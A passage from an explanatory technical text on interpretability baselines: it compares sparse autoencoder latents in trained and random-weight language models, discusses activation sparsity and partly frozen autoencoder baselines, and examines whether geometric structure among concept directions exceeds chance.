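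For clusterability, the non-zero shuffles of the pruned networks already provide the intermediate networks that the decomposition needs. For Fashion-MNIST with dropout, their average n-cut was 1.79. The average n-cut after degree-preserving rewiring, with the weights again placed at random, is still missing. If it were also about 1.79, the number of links each neuron has would account for the whole contribution of the wiring. If it were closer to the 2.02 of the ordinary shuffles, it would matter which neurons the surviving links join.

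## Sparse features in networks that were never trained

Rewiring the links of a graph is one way to randomise a trained network. Researchers who study language models more often analyse activations, and their usual random baseline is the same model with random weights. This baseline has raised doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's activations into simpler parts that people can often describe in words. On a common test, these descriptions are about as accurate for a random model as for a trained one.

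### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations rather than a neuron. With two neurons, for example, three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the direction of the activations shows which one. If two are equally active, their sum is the same as a negative amount of the third. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

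An SAE tries to recover these directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, give the standard form. For a vector of activations x,

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder, W_E and b_E, turns x into a much longer vector h, whose entries are the latents. The decoder, W_D and b_D, rebuilds x by adding up one direction for each active latent. Training minimises

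‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Another common type, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token (a word or piece of a word).

The designer therefore controls how many latents are active, directly through k or indirectly through λ. Heap and colleagues, who compared trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, mostly set k to 32 and used 64 latents per activation dimension. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that makes 262,144 latents, with about 0.01% active on any token. The latents would be just as sparse if the input were noise, so a finding has to concern how well so few latents rebuild the activations, or whether the latents mean anything.

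Good reconstruction is weak evidence too. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent and still teach us nothing. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly every component of trained Pythia-70M, and about as much in the untrained model. An untrained model represents tokens by random vectors, but each token always gets the same vector, and a few common tokens make up most of any text. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well by memorising the vectors of common tokens. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that training doesn't make the activations more regular. A narrower conclusion is safer, because training could replace one kind of regularity with another without changing the explained variance.

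### Scoring explanations

Researchers cannot inspect 262,144 latents by hand, so they automate the work. A language model receives passages on which a latent is strongly active and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic growth". An auto-interpretability score then measures how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active. In the original method, a model used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on each token, and researchers correlated these predictions with the real activity. This is expensive, so most researchers now use simpler classification tests. In "detection", a model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", a model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens.

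Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing and summarised the judgements as the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A high score means the explanation fits the latent's activity, even if the explanation is uninteresting. For example, "the word *small*" would score very well for a latent that is active only on that word.

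### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. For each model, they compared the trained network with its three random versions (untrained, fully re-randomised, and re-randomised except for the trained embeddings) and with the noise control, which receives random vectors instead of words. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write and test explanations of them.

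For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results of the trained network and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. Training SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference in the two models where this was tested. With only 100 latents per SAE, overlapping results can't rule out a small advantage for the trained network, but a large one should have been visible.

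The score is also a poor measure of how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and a k of 4 reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their latents got similar scores. SAEs trained on just one million tokens did score much lower in the later layers, so the score does reflect some faults.

### Single words and broader concepts

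The latents look different in re-randomised and trained networks. In one re-randomised network, a latent was active on the token "Stark", whether it came from Starkville, Tony Stark or a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The explaining model described it as a latent for people or entities with authority over something, which misses the shared token. Another latent was active on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. In the trained network, one latent was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

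Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. If p(v) is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token v, then

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. If 90% of its activity falls on "small" and 10% on "Small", the entropy is 0.33. If the activity is spread evenly over 20 tokens, the entropy is ln 20, or about 3. Heap and colleagues calculated each latent's entropy from the passages on which it was most active.

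| Network | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Rises in later layers | High |
| Random weights | Mostly lower, with no such rise | Often similar to the trained network |
| Trained, with noise as input | High throughout | Near chance |

The last row shows why entropy can't replace the fuzzing score. A latent that responds to nothing in particular also has high entropy, because it is active on many different tokens. The two measures are more useful together. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy generally had worse explanations. This trend was weaker in the trained network, which also had latents with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. One would expect a model to learn latents like these, since they respond to many different words that share a describable meaning.

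Entropy is a rough guide to abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. It treats "small" and "Small" as unrelated tokens. It would also give the same score, 0, to a latent that is active on every "bank" and to one that is active only when "bank" means a riverside, even though only the second depends on context.

### Preserved or created structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the interpretable latents in random networks. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random weights preserve it. Suppose that an input x combines a few active features, listed in a long and mostly empty vector z:

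x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the features' directions. After multiplication by any weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can search for the new directions as easily as for the old ones. This argument covers only multiplication by a matrix. To test the effect of adding a nonlinear function, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with ReLU neurons. When plotted, the inputs formed arms along the features' directions. The outputs also formed arms, with fewer points between them, so the random network seemed to sharpen the structure.

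The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing artificial data with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread. The artificial data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Before the data passed through a random network, an SAE needed far less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the artificial data than in the noise. Afterwards, it needed almost the same amount for both, because the network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input. In a similar test, real word vectors and matching noise both became easier for an SAE to encode after passing through a random network.

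Random networks could preserve sparse structure already in their input or create it themselves, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Two facts suggest preservation. First, each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so something of the original token survives into later layers, whereas the small random networks replaced their input. Second, reconstruction errors in the noise control tended to rise from layer to layer, while those of the other versions fell. This is hard to reconcile with layers creating sparse structure from any input. However, the control used trained weights. Feeding noise to a network with random weights would be a more direct test, but none of the five versions did this.

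### A null for learning

A random network contains nothing the model learned, but its activations on real text still preserve much of its content. The same tokens recur with the same frequencies, and each has a consistent vector. The latent for "Stark" therefore corresponds to a direction that the activations do contain for that token. The noise control removes this consistency, and the scores fall to chance.

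The random networks outscore the noise control, which shows that their latents track something describable in the input. The difference between the trained network and the random ones shows what training added. On the fuzzing test for the larger models, the random networks' advantage over the noise control accounts for nearly all of the distance from chance. A high score is therefore good evidence that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but weak evidence that it reveals something the model learned.

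Equal scores don't mean the trained network's latents are artefacts, either. A latent for economic development and a latent for "Stark" can have equally accurate explanations, but only the first would be surprising in a random network. Heap and colleagues claim that average scores can't show whether SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

Some evidence about a latent cannot come from a random network. Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents in trained Pythia-70M that were active on plural nouns. When they removed these latents from a sentence's subject, such as "the men in the park", the model switched to singular verbs. An untrained model has no grammar to disrupt, so it could not produce this result. They also found that only some of the model's plural-noun latents affected the verb, so an accurate description of when a latent is active does not guarantee that the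 model uses it for a given task.

For claims that a model uses a feature, other interventions on the same trained model are a better baseline than an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether the SAE's own training matters, using SAEs with some parts frozen at random values.

### Tests that favour the trained network

Several other tests do separate trained from random networks. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model's training. The trained network scored only slightly better on auto-interpretability. They suggest that their results may differ from those of Heap and colleagues partly because they used detection instead of fuzzing. This can't explain much, because Heap and colleagues also ran the detection test, and the overlapping results they found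 are compatible with a slight advantage.

The differences were larger on tests that started from a labelled concept. In sparse probing, researchers choose the latent whose activity differs most between two groups of texts, such as biographies of nurses and other biographies, then test how well that latent alone identifies the nurses. The SAEs from the trained network did significantly better, partly because the networks themselves differed. A classifier that could use all the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. Probes on random networks often do well for reasons that have little to do with SAEs. Comparing latents with single activation values from the same network controls for the information already in the activations. In the random network, the latents did about as well as single activation values or worse, so the SAE had not isolated the concepts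 any better than the raw activations did.

The trained network also did better on a test called spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and then switch off the latents most related to gender. If gender and profession have separate latents, the classifier should become better at telling the professions apart.

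The random network scored higher than the trained one on a related test, targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the latents for one category harms only that category's classifier. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the test measures changes in accuracy and classifiers on the random network start from a lower accuracy. They give the same warning about spurious correlation removal, so the result that favours the trained network deserves equal caution.

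Heap and colleagues report that two earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. This fits the Pythia results, where the gap was widest in the smallest models. In 2024, Karvonen and others found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The type of test may matter as much, since the chess study scored latents against known facts about the board, whereas auto-interpretability counts any pattern that a language model can describe, including the presence of a single word.

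Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a difference between a trained and a random network without using labels. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the SAEs' random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Roughly half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth recurred in 5% or fewer. When they repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred reliably across a wide range of similarity thresholds. However, explanations of the random network's latents could get high detection scores.

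This result is slightly puzzling, because if SAEs on random networks mostly learn directions for common tokens, those directions should recur from one SAE to the next. One possible reason they don't is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times as many as these SAEs had latents. Different SAEs may learn directions for different tokens or for different mixtures of them.

Even in trained GPT-2, the latents that failed to recur covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so low recurrence doesn't mean that the activations lack structure. Judging by their explanations, these latents resemble the single-token latents of random networks. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for the latents that recurred.

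The share of unstable latents also depends on the SAE's design. Under 1% were unstable in SAEs with an activity penalty, compared with 5–12% in TopK SAEs. In one layer of trained Pythia-160M, 47% of a TopK SAE's 65,536 latents were unstable. Recurrence is therefore useful for comparing a trained network with a random one when the SAEs have the same design, as they did here, but no fixed level of recurrence shows that a network was trained.

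### Sparse neurons without an autoencoder

Neuron activations in a trained transformer can be sparse even though nobody sets how many neurons are active. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured the share of ReLU neurons with non-zero output in T5, a language model. Before training, about 50% were non-zero, because random weights give positive and negative inputs equally often and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros. After training, the average was 2.7%, and the densest layer had 12%. Here the untrained network is an informative baseline for sparsity itself, because the comparison shows that training causes the change.

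It doesn't show that the network became sparse by finding structure in the data. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training image classifiers on data with some or all of the structure removed.

| Training data for the image classifier | Neurons active after training |
|---|---|
| Real images and labels | 6.3% on average |
| Real images, random labels | Under 10% in every layer |
| Images of random pixels | Under 10% in every layer |
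| Endless new random images with random labels | About 10–20% in the middle layers |

In the last case, the network never saw the same image twice, so it could not learn a rule or memorise the answers. Its activity still ended far below the 50% of an untrained network. This experiment reverses Heap and colleagues' baseline by keeping the training and removing the structure of the data. Most of the sparsity remained, so sparse neurons are poor evidence that a network has found sparse concepts. The data did have some influence, since the middle layers were considerably denser than with real images.

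Li and colleagues suspected the training process itself and proved a result about its first step. Suppose that neuron j has activity a_j and outgoing weights v_j, so that the network's output is f = Σ a_j v_j, and the loss is half the squared distance from the target y. For an active neuron i, the slope of the loss is

v_i · (f − y) = a_i ‖v_i‖² + Σ_(j≠i) a_j (v_i · v_j) − v_i · y

If the outgoing weights are random with a mean of zero, the last two terms average to zero. The first term is positive, so a training step tends to reduce the neuron's activity. An active neuron with random outgoing weights adds only noise to the network's output, so turning it down lowers the error on average. A similar result has been proved for the loss that classifiers normally use. But the proof covers only the last layers, and only at the start of training, since the weights soon come to depend on the targets.

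Later work has tried to close this gap. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) extends the proof to every intermediate layer and attributes the sparsity to weights drifting towards negative values. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to cover deep networks throughout ordinary training. They derive an equation in which the share of active neurons equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, divided by the squared size of the layer's inputs and the squared gradients on its neurons. In their measurements, the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training, so the share of active neurons fell. The equation holds whatever the network does, so the explanation depends on those measurements and on why the denominator grows faster. Both papers look for the cause in training rather than in the data,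 which is consistent with the random-data experiments.

Many current language models use activation functions smoother than ReLU, so their neurons are almost never exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest entries of each activation vector to zero and recorded the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, this share tended to grow with model size.

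An untrained model can't provide a baseline for this measure, because its accuracy is at chance no matter which entries are removed. Even in Gaussian noise, the smaller half of the entries contains only about a fifth of the total magnitude. A model that stays accurate without the smaller half of its activations may therefore have activations no more concentrated than noise, and need not be sparse in the way T5 is.

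## Sparse features built from random directions

Giving a language model random weights tests what the model learned. Another baseline keeps the trained model and its real activations but randomises part of the SAE, to test whether the usual scores show that the SAE's learned directions matter. If an SAE with random directions scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score is no evidence that SAE training found the features the model uses. This would not show that the model lacks such features, because the activations come from a trained model in both cases.

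### Three partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on single layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, which makes 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared ordinary training with three baselines:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder learns which of them to activate for each input.
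- A frozen encoder has random input weights, so chance decides what excites each latent. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They scored reconstruction as the share of variance explained. They scored interpretability with a detection test that uses 100 passages per latent, half of which activate it, so guessing gives 0.5. For probing, they used the best single latent for each concept. For causal editing, they used RAVEL, a test that Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench. It moves latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay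 the same.

The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents active per token. The SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens.

| | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
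| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, as does the best baseline reconstruction score (0.79 against 0.85), but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline achieves all of these scores. The soft-frozen decoder reaches only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder is far behind on reconstruction and editing. Picking the best of several noisy baselines for each test also slightly favours the baselines.

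The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Even so, one of its latents responded to the names of sports teams. This concept comes from the trained language model, which gives related words similar activations. Among 73,728 random directions, a few will happen to single out such a group, and the SAE needs only a threshold to detect it.

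### A small gap or no gap

Korznikov and colleagues also report significance tests, whose results fit poorly with the word "match". They trained SAEs of two designs on three model layers, which gives six settings, and used three random seeds in each. In every setting they compared ordinary training with five partly frozen variants, for a total of 30 comparisons per score. There are five variants because they tried two kinds of random direction for the fully frozen baselines. The table counts the comparisons in which ordinary training scored significantly better at the 5% level.

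| | All baselines | Soft-frozen decoder | Fully frozen decoder or encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 30 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Probing | 21 of 30 | 2 of 6 | 19 of 24 |
| Causal editing | 20 of 30 | 0 of 6 | 20 of 24 |

If ordinary training made no difference, we would expect one or two wins out of 30 by chance. One frozen run collapsed and explained none of the variance, which adds one easy win to each row, but removing that run changes little. Ordinary training clearly beats the fully frozen baselines, and almost all the evidence for a match comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

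A non-significant difference also does not establish a match. In the main probing comparison, the gap is 0.029. With three seeds each, its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.08, so the true gap could plausibly be zero or nearly three times as large as the one observed. Ordinary training also beat the soft-frozen decoder on probing in all six settings, although only two of the differences were significant. That pattern suggests a small but real gap. To show a match, researchers would have to specify the largest difference they consider unimportant and then show that the real one is smaller.

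The tests themselves add noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE five times with different seeds. For one-latent probing, the scores from two single evaluations had to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016 with 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues sampled only 200. In one of Chanin's tests, scores varied about three times as much with 200 latents as with 1,000. A gap of 0.03 in interpretability could therefore be real or just noise.

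Causal editing has a different problem. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always fail to change the intended fact and always leave the others the same. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including those trained in the ordinary way. The collapsed SAE scored 0.485, against 0.527 for ordinary training in the same setting. Four of the six settings therefore leave hardly any room for an SAE to do well, and a gap of 1% or 2% there is uninformative. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the test works, the soft-frozen decoder tied with ordinary training, while the fully frozen baselines scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

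### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows a turn of 37 degrees. If r is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.02, so nearly every direction is almost at right angles to r. Whatever feature would be useful, the latent can therefore turn until its cosine with that feature is about 0.6. By chance alone, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

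Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint rules out learning real features. They calculate that the chance that any latent can point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is sound, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. The encoder can still learn exactly when the feature is present. The decoder then writes a vector with a large component along the feature, and other latents can correct some of the error from the random rest of that vector.

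They chose 0.8 because ordinary SAEs seem to learn mostly through small adjustments. In one ordinary run, the SAE explained 82% of the variance after a tenth of its training, compared with 86% at the end, and many of its directions still had a cosine near 0.8 with their starting points. This suggests that the soft-frozen decoder is more like the decoder of an SAE stopped early than a random one, because it can turn about as far as an ordinary decoder does in the first tenth of training, when most of the improvement in reconstruction happens.

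Tighter limits on turning show how much it matters. These results are again for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, all starting from directions spread evenly over the sphere.

| Minimum cosine | Largest turn | Largest new component | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
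| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But in the last row, which comes from their main experiments, removing the final 18 degrees of rotation lowers reconstruction by 0.26 and editing by 0.12, more than all the earlier restrictions combined. This supports the idea that much of what an SAE learns comes from small adjustments, but it also means that an SAE that can make those adjustments is a poor random baseline.

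Probing scores don't follow the same pattern and are even slightly higher with a frozen decoder, probably because probing never uses the decoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a published Gemma SAE among its latents. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active latents. Probing here used the best five latents.

| | Probing | Interpretability | Causal editing |
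|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAE | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Probing and interpretability tests depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the relevant baseline for these two tests is an SAE with a frozen random encoder. Ordinarily trained SAEs significantly outperformed that baseline in 11 of 12 probing comparisons. Editing depends on both the encoder and the decoder, and freezing either one lowers the score where the test can detect a drop.

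The fully random SAE scored lower on everything, so the tests do detect an SAE that has learned nothing. But it reached 0.744 on probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When a test picks the best latents from thousands, some random ones will correlate with the concept. A probing score of 0.8 is much less impressive compared with 0.744 than with 0.5.

### Two kinds of random direction

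The fully frozen baselines come in two versions. In the isotropic version, the random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. In the covariance-matched version, Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real activations, then scaled them to unit length. These directions tend to point where activations vary most, but they contain no other information about the data.

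For a frozen decoder, the isotropic null tests whether the choice of directions matters at all, while the covariance-matched null tests whether it matters beyond knowing where the activations spread out. Similarly, a random graph can preserve only the density of links or also every node's degree. The choice of null has a large effect on reconstruction. With BatchTopK SAEs, matching the covariance raised the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 on layer 12 of Gemma, from 0.40 to 0.56 on layer 19 and from 0.27 to 0.43 on Llama. Each increase closes about 30% of the gap to ordinary training, so a simple covariance estimate accounts for part of an SAE's advantage over isotropic directions. Probing results changed by only about 0.02 and got worse in one case.

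Matching the data's covariance does not always make a random baseline stronger. For the frozen encoder on layer 12, it lowered the explained variance from 0.475 to 0.112. With JumpReLU, the other SAE design, the explained variance fell from 0.609 to just below zero, which is worse than predicting the average activation every time. A plausible explanation is that a few dimensions carry much of the variance, so the matched directions resemble one another and the latents all respond to the same things. The drop was much smaller on the other two layers. For each baseline, Korznikov and colleagues used the version that scored better, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the other two. This makes the test harder for an SAE to pass, and it is the right choice if the claim is that learning adds something no simpler substitute provides.

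### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, they explained 71% and recovered 297 and 225 features respectively, nearly all of them common. Three of the four designs tested recovered 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. TopK was also the best of the four on a more structured artificial dataset, with an average best cosine of 0.64 against 0.31–0.44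 for the others at the same sparsity. But on real activations, its frozen versions stayed about as close to ordinary training as those of the other designs.

The experiment is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not imply recovered features, but weaker evidence that SAEs fail on language models, because the artificial task may be harder than the real one. By a common rule of thumb, working out which k of N known features are active takes about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the artificial data have. For the Gemma SAEs, with 160 active out of 73,728, it is about 1,960, which is within Gemma's 2,304. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many features Gemma has. TopK's 43% also shows that the artificial task is far from impossible.

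In 100 dimensions, the probability that a random direction reaches a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is less than 10⁻²⁰. A frozen decoder would therefore recover none of the features, so even 7% is far above chance. This test clearly separates learned directions from random ones, unlike the scores on real activations, but ordinary SAEs still do badly on it in absolute terms.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that a latent is active when its feature is present, either. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) matched latents to known features in a small artificial model, requiring a cosine of at least 0.90 and ignoring its sign. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. Some failures arose because ignoring the sign let a single latent match two features that pointed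 in opposite directions. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this mistake by taking the sign into account, but their count still doesn't account for when the latents are active.

### Replies and later studies

The first version of the abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The version listed by ICML concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better, because a weak metric can give similar scores to a good SAE and a bad one.

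Chanin's audit partly supports probing. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that recovered the features better also tended to score higher on probing, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features the SAEs had room to learn. Probing scores can therefore help rank trained SAEs even if a partly random SAE scores nearly as well. But when probes could use 16 latents, they identified single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two other SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did worse. Their scores fell as training went on when the tests switched off 500 latents.

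Several later SAE studies have also used random controls, with varying strictness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAEs trained on CLIP, an image model, with an untrained SAE and with random activations. How badly the controls did depended heavily on the score. One of the paper's proposed scores fell almost to zero for both controls, two other scores hardly changed, and a third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

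The clearest advantage for trained SAEs appears in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which uses latents to match entries in formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and biomedicine. The researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width, 131,072 latents, and decided in advance to keep their title only if the real SAE was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They eventually ran 17, and the SAE was ahead in 16. The control was at a slight disadvantage. It averaged about 123 active latents, close to the SAE's 128, but its median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the calibration sample. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, SAE features also outscored a random dictionary with the same number of active latents.

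Both of those controls have encoders that learned nothing, so they are easier to beat than a frozen decoder with a trained encoder. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the harder baseline, with 18 frozen-decoder runs alongside 90 ordinary ones on satellite data. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) pairs five trained SAEs with five that have random decoders. It also includes a control that replaces the activations with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, to test whether a result depends on anything in the activations beyond their covariance.

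## Shapes and clusters among learned concepts

An SAE produces a long list of directions, and several research groups have studied how such directions relate to one another. In the best-known example, the vectors for *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* form an approximate parallelogram. Other studies report loops, right angles between general and specific concepts, categories at the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions), and clusters that resemble the lobes of a brain. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some of these shapes appear even among random directions.

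### What random directions look like

Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages 0 and has a typical size of

1/√d

In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs lie within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, adds that the possible number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By a standard bound, 2,048 dimensions can hold more than 700 million directions with no pairwise cosine above 0.2.

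We should therefore expect two unrelated concept vectors to be at a right angle, and a cosine of 0.3 between them would be surprising. But the cosine expected by chance depends on which vectors are compared. If p and c are random vectors of equal length, the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71, because c − p contains −p. For three such vectors a, b and c, the differences b − a and c − a have a cosine of about 0.5, because both contain −a.

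In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b by computing the difference between every pair of SAE directions and clustering the differences. They found mostly noise. Differences between random directions would also tend to form clusters, one for each shared starting point.

They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups, to the model's activations on known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. The parallelograms became much clearer, partly because the projection removed a direction that tracked word length. However, when there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, this method can separate any groups, including random ones. They don't report testing it with the pairs shuffled among the groups, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the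 model rather than the method.

### Lobes among sparse features

The same study reports that SAE latents form "lobes". To find them, Li, Michaud and colleagues ran up to 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of latents they computed the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁•n₀•n•₁n•₀)

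Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents were active, n₀₀ the number in which neither was, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one was. The denominator uses the number of blocks in which each latent was active and the number in which it was inactive. Spectral clustering on these values gave the lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

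The clustering never used the latents' directions, so a match between lobes and directions isn't built in. Two tests looked for one.

| | Matching clusters | Predicting the lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agreement between the lobes and clusters of similar directions | Accuracy of a classifier that predicts a latent's lobe from its direction |
| Null | Shuffled cluster labels | Random Gaussian directions |
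| Keeps | Sizes of the lobes and clusters | The lobes, the number of latents and dimensions |
| Destroys | Which latent is in which cluster | Everything about the real directions |
| Distance from the null | 954 standard deviations | 74 standard deviations |

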